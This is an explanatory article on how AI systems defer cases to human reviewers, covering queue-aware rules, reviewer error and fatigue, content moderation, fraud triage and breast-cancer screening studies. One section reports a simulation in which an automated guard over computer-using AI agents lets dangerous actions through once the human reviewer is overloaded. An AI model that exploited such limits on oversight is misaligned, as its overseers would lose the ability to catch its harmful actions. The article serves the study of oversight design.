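A fixed threshold defers the same cases whether the reviewers are idle or a week behind. In October 2026, researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm worked out a rule that takes the backlog into account. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, consider a large language model (LLM) that answers one query at a time and can pass a query to a queue of experts. They count three costs:

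- a wrong answer from the LLM costs 1
- each expert review costs 0.25
- each query in the queue costs 0.03 for every round it waits

In the main experiments, the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, where a round is the time between one query and the next. The queue holds at most eight queries, and when it is full, the system has to release the LLM's answer.

The system should defer a query if:

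- expected cost of the LLM's error > marginal cost of a review

The *marginal cost* of deferring a query is the 0.25 for the review plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding it to the queue. That increase includes the query's own wait, the wait it causes for others, and the errors on later queries that the system can't defer because the queue is longer. Saketos and colleagues prove that the marginal cost never falls as the backlog grows. The LLM therefore has to be less and less reliable on a query before deferring it is worthwhile.

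The last round is the easiest to calculate, because no later queries can arrive. A query deferred to an empty queue waits an average of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 further rounds, which costs about 0.06. The marginal cost is then 0.31, so the system defers the query only if the LLM has less than a 69% chance of being right. With b queries already waiting, the marginal cost is 0.25 + 0.03 × ((b + 1) / 0.35 − 1):

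| Queries already waiting | Marginal cost of a review | Defer if the LLM's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 8 | – | never |

In earlier rounds, these cut-offs can only be the same or lower, because a deferred query may also hold up later ones.

The rule depends on how often the LLM is right at each confidence level. In the experiments, the LLM answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. The system estimated the accuracy at each level from the experts' answers. It received those answers only for the queries it deferred, a problem that a later section covers. To avoid relying on the LLM too soon, it kept its estimates low until it had enough reviews.

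The researchers ran the system on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with 100,000 queries per run and the answer key standing in for the experts. They measured how much worse the system did than an ideal policy that knew every accuracy from the start. Rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse than rules that considered it whenever reviews could fall behind. Considering the queue didn't help when the experts always finished before the next query arrived.

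In the experiments, when all 20 answers to a medical question from the smaller of two LLMs agreed, they were wrong 32% of the time. A version of the rule that treated 100% agreement as 100% accuracy had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best learning version. On the mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, the same shortcut did fairly well.

### When the experts can be wrong

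The KTH experts always give the right answer. If they can make mistakes, deferring a query no longer removes the whole expected cost of the LLM's error. With c for the cost of a wrong answer, the two options at a given confidence level cost:

- answer: c × (LLM's error rate)
- defer: marginal cost of a review + c × (reviewer's error rate)

The system should therefore defer if:

- c × (LLM's error rate − reviewer's error rate) > marginal cost of a review

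The difference in brackets is the value of review at that confidence level. The marginal cost must also be recalculated. It will fall or stay the same, because the later reviews that a longer queue prevents are now worth less.

Suppose the LLM has a 45% chance of being wrong, the queue is empty, and a review in the last round carries a penalty of 0.31. A system designed for reviewers who are never wrong defers the query, because a review would reduce the expected error by 0.45. If reviewers are wrong on 25% of such queries, a review reduces the expected error by only 0.20, which is less than the penalty, so the system should answer instead. Deferral is worthwhile only if reviewers are wrong less than about 14% of the time.

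The camera-trap experiment is a more extreme example. The model was wrong on about 42% of the deferred photographs, and people were wrong on about 40%. With the KTH costs, a rule that assumes perfect reviewers would defer these photographs to an empty queue at a deferral cost of 0.31 each, even though review would lower the error rate by only 0.02. The photographs would fill the queue and keep reviewers from cases where they could correct more mistakes. Cases that are hard for both the model and people therefore do more harm when reviewers are scarce.

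### Harmful posts that stay up while they wait

Online platforms have very few reviewers for the number of posts they handle. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. The platform has to keep or remove a post at once, and can also send it to a reviewer, who may later reverse the decision. If the first decision is wrong, the harm continues until the review, so even a correct review doesn't prevent the harm if it comes too late.

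Platforms commonly set two thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. They remove posts above the upper one, keep posts below the lower one and review those in between. Lykouris and Weng object that this rule can send the wrong posts to reviewers, even with accurate estimates, because it ignores how widely harm varies among posts that look alike to the model.

In an invented example, half the posts of type A do 1 unit of harm an hour and half do 1 unit of good, so the average is zero. Of type B posts, 90% do 2 units of good an hour and 10% do 10 units of harm, so the average is 0.8 units of good. Under the two thresholds, type A would go to reviewers because it is borderline. But keeping every post would cause an average of 0.5 units of avoidable harm an hour per type A post and 1 unit per type B post. Reviewing type B therefore prevents twice as much harm per post, even though the model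 is right about 90% of type B posts and only half of type A.

Fixed thresholds also can't respond to changes in the number of posts or reviewers. Lykouris and Weng's alternative is to send a post for review only if:

- weight × (avoidable harm per hour) × (hours the post stays visible) ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

Suppose each post of a certain type does 0.1 units of avoidable harm an hour for 200 hours, or 20 units in total. With a weight of 0.5, the platform sends posts of this type to reviewers as long as no more than 10 of them are waiting. Reviewers take the next post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how quickly they can review each type.

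The rule does not require a forecast of how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be working. Lykouris and Weng compare it with an idealised plan that stays within the limits on staff time but has no waiting. If posts stay visible 100 times longer, the upper limit on the rule's extra loss grows about tenfold. They give examples where the extra loss grows a hundredfold for policies that rely only on the model or send every post to people. They also report that the rule did substantially better in simulations than rules that ignore congestion.

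Their reviewers, like the KTH experts, always find the truth. If reviewers could make mistakes, the avoidable harm in the formula would have to include only the harm that a review actually prevents. In type B, a moderator who misses half the harmful posts but never removes a good one would prevent 0.5 units of harm an hour instead of 1.

### Several reviewers, each with a limit

Most organisations have more than one reviewer, and an accurate one can't take every case. A simple solution is to send each case to the best reviewer who still has time. But this can waste the strongest reviewer on cases that a colleague would handle almost as well. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case:

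| | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 95% | 94% |
| Second case | 90% | 60% |

If Ana gets the first case because she is slightly better at it, Ben gets the second, and together they make an expected 0.45 mistakes. If they swap cases, the expected number falls to 0.16.

Alves and colleagues avoid this by assigning a whole batch of cases at once. They estimate each analyst's chance of error, then use standard optimisation software to search for the assignment with the lowest expected loss that keeps everyone within their workload limit. An operator can change the limits every day without retraining the model. The estimates need only one analyst's past decision on each case, the kind of record an ordinary fraud team already has.

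The researchers tested the method on applications for bank accounts that a screening model had flagged as possible fraud. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier each had to take about a tenth of the flagged cases. The next table gives the cost of mistakes per 100 flagged applications, where missing a fraud costs 1. The cost of rejecting an honest applicant and the share of honest applicants flagged both varied between tests:

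| Honest applicants flagged | Cost of rejecting one | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Best analyst with time left | Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

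In every row, random assignment achieves about half or more of the improvement over the classifier alone. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having analysts decide most cases, and the rest from matching cases to analysts. In the first row, matching adds almost nothing, and the method was not statistically better than random assignment. When rejecting an honest case carried the lowest penalty, ranking analysts' decisions by their estimated chance of error was less accurate than ranking them at random.

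The method that sent each case to the best analyst with time left also estimated each analyst's errors with a separate model, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of planning a whole batch. The test doesn't show what happens when cases exceed the team's capacity either, because every analyst had a quota to fill.

Assigning cases in a batch means waiting until the batch is complete. Wu and colleagues instead assign each case as it arrives and adjust the threshold for sending a case to review. Suppose reviewers should get 10% of cases. A counter rises by 0.9 whenever a reviewer gets a case and falls by 0.1 whenever the model does, but never goes below zero. Multiplying the counter by a constant, say 5 points, gives the threshold. If the counter starts at zero and two cases in a row go to reviewers, the threshold becomes 1.8 × 5 = 9 points, so the next case goes to a reviewer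 only if the estimated value of review is above 9 points. If the model takes the next 18 cases, the threshold returns to zero. The full method also keeps a counter for the model, which this example ignores.

A larger constant keeps the reviewers closer to their 10% share, but the workload penalty then overrides differences in accuracy more often. The method estimates everyone's accuracy from results as it runs, and its main version assumes that the correct answer arrives right after each decision. Wu and colleagues report consistent gains on tabular data, images and text, for both people and AI models. However, they compared the method with assignment that ignores the features of each case, which is a weaker baseline than confidence-based deferral.

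The counter tracks a long-run share, so a reviewer can be well within her 10% limit and still have 30 cases waiting. This method and that of Alves and colleagues both leave out waiting time. The KTH and content-moderation models include waiting time but not reviewer mistakes. An operator whose reviewers are slow and make mistakes needs a model that includes both, and could start by including the value of review in the KTH rule, as described above.

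### Surges

The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, so that a busy hour happens only by chance. But one event can make many cases hard at once. After a breaking news story, thousands of posts may use words and images that were not in a moderation model's training data. A new scanner can make all of a hospital's images differ from those its model was trained on. The model's confidence then drops on all these cases together, and a fixed threshold defers them all.

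Suppose a team that can review 100 cases a day normally gets 80, and one day an event adds 300. The team ends that day with 280 cases left over and, with only 20 spare reviews a day, needs another 14 days to clear them. A team that normally gets 95 cases would need another 59 days. The two teams' average waiting times on normal days give little warning of this gap, since they differ by only about an hour, assuming an eight-hour working day.

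A system could instead always defer the same share of cases, such as the 10% in which the model is least confident. This keeps the queue short, but the model then decides most of the surge itself, even though it has become less accurate on those cases. The past relation between its confidence and its accuracy may also no longer hold. The KTH method assumes that this relation stays the same, so it could keep using old estimates during a surge until enough new reviews came in.

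Lykouris and Weng's rule allows for changes in arrivals and staffing. It counts waiting posts of each type separately, so a flood of one type makes it harder for more posts of that type to enter the queue, but no harder for other types. The other types may still wait longer, because reviewers turn first to the longest line. No rule can help if reviewers start too late. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, every post arrives while no reviewers are working and is no longer visible by the time they start.

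A surge can also raise the value of review, because people may understand a new event that the model's training data didn't cover. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of the 300 extra cases and reviewers on 10%, while review lowers the error rate on the 80 ordinary cases by 5 percentage points. If the team reviews the ordinary cases first, its 100 reviews remove 80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.30 = 10 errors that day. If it spends all 100 on the extra cases, it removes 30. The other 200 extra cases still have to wait or go out with the model's answers, about 80 of which would be wrong.

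## Do reviewers stay as accurate when they see only the deferred cases?

The calculations so far have assumed that a reviewer's chance of error on a given case is fixed. An operator would usually estimate it from past work, when the same people decided every case without an AI system. Under deferral, the average case is harder, reviewers know that the model didn't answer, they may see more hard cases per hour, and they no longer have the easy cases to practise on.

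An operator can allow for the harder mix of cases by checking how accurate reviewers were in the past on the kind of case the system now defers. The other changes are more difficult to allow for because they may alter how the same person decides the same case. In the hospital example, deferral would no longer reduce errors if the new working conditions raised the doctors' error rate on deferred scans from 15% to the model's 20%.

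### When clinicians learn that the AI has withheld its answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how 259 clinicians from nine US states respond to a deferral. About seven in ten were attending physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each read nine cases from a set of 45, all based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them, so each case needed three diagnoses and three treatment decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

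All the clinicians read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The 125 clinicians in one group saw the AI model's score for every condition, even when it was wrong. The 134 in the other group saw only some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. Before continuing, this second group had to confirm in a quiz that a deferral doesn't indicate whether the patient has the condition.

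The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, hiding every wrong score and a few right ones. No working system could do this, but this design separates the effect of the message from the quality of the deferral rule.

The next table covers only the conditions whose scores the second group couldn't see. The figures come from the paper's August 2025 version, *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*:

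| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatments | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Withholding the wrong scores undid most of the harm to diagnosis, and the remaining two-point difference from working without AI was not statistically significant. But clinicians made different kinds of mistakes than they did without AI, which diagnostic accuracy alone doesn't show. They missed more conditions and diagnosed fewer that patients didn't have. The increase in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. In the paper's later version, missed treatments increased most among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

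About half the judgments in the table concerned a condition that the patient had, so clinicians made about 33 diagnostic mistakes per 100 judgments without AI and 33.5 when the model deferred. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it. If a missed diagnosis counts five times as much as a false one, the weighted total rises 13%, from 111 to 125.5.

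The researchers suggest several explanations. Despite the quiz, some clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily than those without. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI). This perceived difficulty may have led them to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

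The cases without AI always came first, which weakens the comparison with unaided work. Clinicians could have missed more conditions later in the survey simply because they had grown tired or impatient. They were also answering online, with no patient at risk. The system withheld only part of its advice on each patient, whereas in ordinary deferral the model gives the reviewer no answer. In the camera-trap experiment, where the model gave a single answer or none, participants who learned of the deferral did 3.5 points better. An operator can't tell in advance which way a deferral message will shift reviewers' decisions, so it needs testing with the reviewers who will do the work.

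The unaided cases give another measure of how much the mix of cases matters. Clinicians without AI were right on 80% of the diagnoses that the model got right, compared with 66% of those in the table.

### A reviewer who tires

Most learning-to-defer methods assume that a reviewer is as accurate on the hundredth case of a session as on the tenth. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace this assumption with a curve. Accuracy rises while the reviewer warms up, then falls as she tires. If n is the number of cases she has reviewed so far:

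- during warm-up, accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n at the peak)²
- after the peak, accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − n at mid-decline)))

The constant k sets how steep the decline is. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%, with k = 0.09. In a session of 200 cases, the peak comes after 5 reviews and the middle of the decline after 100:

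| Cases reviewed so far | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 60 | 94% |
| 80 | 89% |
| 100 | 72.5% |
| 120 | 56% |
| 150 | 50% |

The deferral rule depends on both the image and the number of cases the reviewer has already decided. The researchers train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Over many simulated sessions, the rule receives a reward for each correct final answer and a penalty if it defers too many or too few cases. Because the rewards cover the whole session, the rule can learn to save the reviewer for later cases where she will be more useful. Each training session uses a different curve, so the finished rule doesn't need to know a particular reviewer's curve.

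Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on four image collections. Averaged over all levels of coverage, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than that of the best of four older methods. On one collection, they also varied how fast the reviewer tired and trained every method on the matching curve. The rule's advantage over the best older method was 0.8 points with little fatigue, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue, as expected if the gain comes from accounting for fatigue.

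All the reviewers in these tests were simulated. The researchers based the shape of the curve on work in psychology but chose the numbers themselves. In one check, they used a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but they applied it to simulated answers about images of colon tissue. At a given level of tiredness, the simulated reviewer is equally likely to be wrong on every image. The tests therefore leave out the possibility that images the model finds hard are also hard for people, and they don't show what happens when a tired person gets only those images.

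### Following a reviewer's recent record

The number of cases a reviewer has handled doesn't show whether she is tired or has just had a break. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses her recent results instead. The system is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. For each new case, it receives the input and whether the reviewer's last known answer was right. It defers to her more often when she is doing well.

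The main test used CIFAR-10 pictures and the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers whose performance changed over a session. With simulated answers that followed these curves, the system was more accurate than an ordinary learned rule by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. Replaying the workers' actual answers in their original order gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

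The replay is better evidence than the simulation because the real answers also reflect which pictures each worker found hard. But these workers were examples of drift, and the method would gain less with a steadier worker.

Most of the improvement came from learning how each worker's accuracy usually changed during a session. A version that never received the worker's results still gained 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points. Receiving the results helped more when the simulated worker departed from the usual pattern, adding up to about 0.6 points when accuracy dropped suddenly. An organisation whose reviewers tire predictably might get most of the benefit from a deferral rule that depends on the time of day.

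For a test on chest X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of a working week from a study of trainee radiologists and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system again did better than the ordinary rule, but the size of that gain does not predict how much a real hospital would gain.

A system that tracks a reviewer's results can do so only on deferred cases. If it stops deferring to her after a bad hour, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending her an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the records to monitor individual workers, and that nobody has yet tested the system with clinicians or moderators.

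### Why deferring everything can do worse

If reviewers make more mistakes as their load grows, deferring a case can also affect the cases they review after it:

- change in expected errors = (reviewer's error rate on this case − model's error rate on it) + (number of later reviews × rise in the reviewer's error rate)

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong on a case and the reviewer has a 15% chance. Deferring the case to her removes 0.05 expected errors. But if she then has 100 more cases to review, and the extra work raises her error rate on each by 0.1 percentage points, deferring the case also adds 0.1 expected errors. Total error goes up, so a system that defers whenever the reviewer is less likely than the model to be wrong would defer too much.

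Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for AI agents that carry out actions on a computer, such as running commands and editing files. An automated guard lets some actions go ahead and passes the others to a person. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity C, and then becomes less reliable with each further review. After ℓ reviews:

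- chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, she is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points per review until she reaches 20% at the 65th. If the guard defers too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it defers too much, the tired reviewer approves them:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to defer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is deferred |
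|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best setting lets through 42% of dangerous actions, while full deferral lets through 57%. These rates are high partly because the guard is weak and the set of actions is deliberately difficult.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers. Under the same formula, a team that brought in a fresh reviewer after every 25 actions could defer everything and miss nothing. Deferring less is the best response only when nobody else can take over and a break doesn't help.

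### What happens in real screening work

Field measurements are less discouraging than these curves. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. They compared the experts' decisions by how many women's mammograms each expert had read since last taking a break of at least 20 minutes.

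The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The average time per case fell from about 74 seconds to 55.

Easier cases later in a session could have produced the same pattern. The researchers checked this using a part of the original trial in which two experts read the same batch in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the change.

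These results differ sharply from some measurements made outside normal work. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop where 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. In the English programme, that share rose from 95.3% to 96.5% over the first session of the day.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier field studies. A wartime report on radar operators described a drop in detection after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later radar study and a study of airport baggage screeners found none. The fourth study covered 610,104 women in Norway. As radiologists worked through the first 100 cases after a break, the number of cancers they found fell by about 0.2 per 1,000 women (5%), and their false recalls fell by about 10 per 1,000.

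In both countries, readers may have become less willing to recall women as a session went on, rather than less able to see cancer. A fatigue curve with a single accuracy figure can't represent such a change. Taken at face value, the Norwegian figures imply that the change reduces the average harm per case unless a missed cancer is more than 50 times as harmful as a false recall (10 / 0.2).

The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, and read ordinary screening cases, fewer than 1% of which led to a cancer diagnosis at screening. Reviewers with a queue of deferred cases get harder material and may feel unable to stop while a backlog grows, so the results don't rule out fatigue among these reviewers. But they suggest that a hospital should measure fatigue in its own readers before adopting a laboratory fatigue curve or limiting how long they can read.

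### A richer mix can help reviewers pay attention

Deferral may even make reviewers better at finding targets if it makes targets more common among the cases they see, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

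Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. They missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than radiologists had missed in normal work.

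Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show cancer. A system clears 9,100 scans, including 10 with cancer, and defers the other 900, so 10% of the reviewer's scans show cancer instead of 1%. If she missed 30% of cancers when she read everything, an operator would forecast that she will miss 27 of the 90 deferred cancers, which makes 37 with the 10 the system missed. If the higher share of cancers lowers her miss rate to 16%, as in the laboratory, she misses about 14 and the total is about 24. That is fewer than the 30 she would miss if she read every scan.

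The deferred cancers may be harder to see, however, which would offset some of this gain. People may also find more cancers partly because they become more willing to report one, which would increase false alarms too. Serious cases also make up a larger share of what reviewers see only if the cases the system keeps are mostly harmless. If it defers almost everything, serious cases remain nearly as rare as before.

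### Losing practice on the easy cases

Reviewers' attention can change within a session, but their skill fades more slowly. Bainbridge (1983) described how automation takes over the ordinary work that keeps operators competent, yet leaves them to handle the situations it can't. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this problem in an organisation that checks its work with both people and an automated checker.

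In the model, practice keeps people skilled but costs money. The better the automated checker is, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it works, so the organisation pays for less practice. The researchers compare two versions of the checker, with invented settings:

| | Errors detected while the checker works | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Less informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
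| More informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the better checker, the organisation stops routine practice. When the checker fails, the staff start training again, but the gap takes ten periods to shrink to six points. They can recover some detection sooner by accepting more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

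Retraining can't improve decisions made before it takes effect, so staff need spare skill at the start. If they lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes effect in the fourth, they must start with 1.372 times the skill they will need, because 1.372 × 0.9³ is about 1.

Reviewers continue to practise on the deferred cases, so their skill on hard cases may hold up or even improve if they get enough of them. They lose practice on ordinary cases, which would matter if the model went offline or if a new scanner made it uncertain about every image. New staff might be affected more, since they would have to start with the hardest cases.

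The best-known field evidence on skill loss under AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the published objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The study is also only indirect evidence about deferral, because the AI assisted doctors during examinations and did not take easy patients away from them.

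Aviation has a longer record. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills needed for manual flight. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

Some regulators therefore require practice. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay active. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days.

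*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task to prevent fatigue and disengagement. Similarly, a hospital that defers scans could give each radiologist some ordinary scans to read without the model. This would leave less time for deferred scans. If 10 of a radiologist's 100 daily readings are ordinary scans, she has time for only 90 deferred ones, or slightly more if the ordinary scans are quicker to read.

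## What has deferral achieved in breast-cancer screening?

Breast-cancer screening has trained reviewers doing their normal work and a way to find out later who was wrong, both of which most of the studies above lacked. Researchers have simulated deferral using more than a million past mammograms and have tried two related arrangements with more than half a million women.

### How screening finds and misses cancers

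In Germany's national programme, women aged 50 to 69 have two X-rays taken of each breast. Two radiologists read the images independently, though some other countries use only one reader. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, and they recall the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this programme. Out of every 1,000 women, radiologists recalled about 42 and found cancer in about 6.

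With so few cancers, a single error rate is not very informative. A system that cleared every woman would be wrong only 0.6% of the time but find no cancers. Studies therefore report *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom the readers flag, and *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom they clear.

Some misses become known only later, as *interval cancers*, which cause symptoms after a normal screening result and before the next screening. About 30% of cancers in screened women appear this way, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grew quickly after the screening, some didn't show up on the mammogram, and the radiologist overlooked the rest.

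### A simulation on past German mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated deferral, in the sense used here, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their AI model scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. The system clears examinations that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and passes the rest to a radiologist without showing the score.

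The data came from 1,193,197 examinations at eight German screening sites between 2007 and 2020. The researchers trained the model on data from six sites and chose thresholds on a separate part of that data. In their main setting, the lower threshold cleared 3% of women with cancer and the upper one flagged 2% of healthy women. They tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from the other two sites, weighting the results to match the usual mix of cases.

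The next table gives the results at those two sites. The last three columns show them as errors per 10,000 women, assuming 60 have cancer. A false alarm at this stage sends a healthy woman's images to the consensus conference, which may still clear her.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 9.2 | 865 | 8.7% |
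| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | 7.7 | 656 | 6.6% |
| AI with deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% | 6.1 | 567 | 5.7% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either. The AI cleared 63% of the healthy women without a radiologist. The combination's entire gain over a radiologist working alone comes from the cases the AI was confident about, where it separated cancers from normal examinations better than the radiologists did.

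The same figures give a rough estimate of how much review helps. The AI working alone uses a single threshold that lies between the two used for deferral, so the two arrangements can give different answers only on the deferred cases. If the upper threshold flagged 2% of healthy women at the new sites too, the system deferred about 35% of the healthy women there. Among those deferred, the AI would have raised a false alarm for about 19%, and the radiologists did so for about 11%.

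The radiologists' average false-alarm rate was 6.6%, so they also found the deferred cases harder than usual. Deferral removed a little under half of the false alarms that perfect reviewers would have removed. That is less than would be predicted from the AI's curve, but far more than the estimated 5% or so in the camera-trap experiment.

Moving the thresholds changes the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. In the setting that automated most, the AI cleared 73.8% of healthy women, and specificity rose to 95.9%. Sensitivity was 86.8%, slightly below the radiologist's, though the difference was not statistically significant. The most cautious setting cleared 44.5% of healthy women, with a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 91.0%.

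Leibig and colleagues included the upper threshold because earlier simulations, in which the AI only cleared women, had suggested that greatly reducing the workload could lead to too many missed cancers. The upper threshold compensates for those misses by catching cancers that the radiologist would have missed.

### What the simulation assumes

For the deferred cases, the study used radiologists' original decisions instead of having the cases read again. The radiologists had made those decisions without AI, when the hard cases were mixed in with easy ones. The main assumption is that they would decide the same way if they saw only the deferred cases, but they might not, for several reasons given in the last section.

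One of those reasons probably matters less here. The AI removes obvious cancers as well as obvious normals, so Leibig and colleagues expect cancer to be about as common among the deferred cases as among all women. The proportion of cancers would therefore neither help nor hurt radiologists much.

The simulation also assumes that nobody overrules the AI when it is confident. It includes only cancers that the screening programme found, so it leaves out every cancer that both original readers missed. The radiologist's 87.2% is a share of what two readers found together. The German programme found about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the test sites found the same share, a single radiologist found about 61% of all cancers. The AI might have caught some of the others, but these data can't show how many.

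The study's funder was Vara, the company that develops the software, and several of the researchers work there.

### Learning the thresholds from clinicians' past decisions

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoDoC, a system that can be added to an existing diagnostic AI. CoDoC learns from past cases for which the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis are all known. It uses these cases to identify the scores at which the AI has been more reliable than the clinicians. It then accepts the AI's answer at those scores and defers to clinicians at the rest.

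This is a version of the simple post-hoc rule described earlier, and it has the same weakness. It treats two mammograms with the same score alike, even if one shows a kind of lesion that radiologists often miss.

In a test on past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC deferred to the screening programme's full workflow, in which two readers decide and an arbitrator settles disagreements. Compared with that workflow alone, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The workflow is a stronger comparison than the single radiologist in Leibig and colleagues' study. But both studies used past decisions, and DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that helped develop CoDoC, describes the settings as "hypothetical".

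### PRAIM: the same approach in working clinics

The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues evaluated a later version of Vara's software at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the AI made no decisions alone. It tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before they read the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a warning only after a radiologist had judged the examination to be normal. The radiologist could then change the decision or dismiss the warning.

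Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

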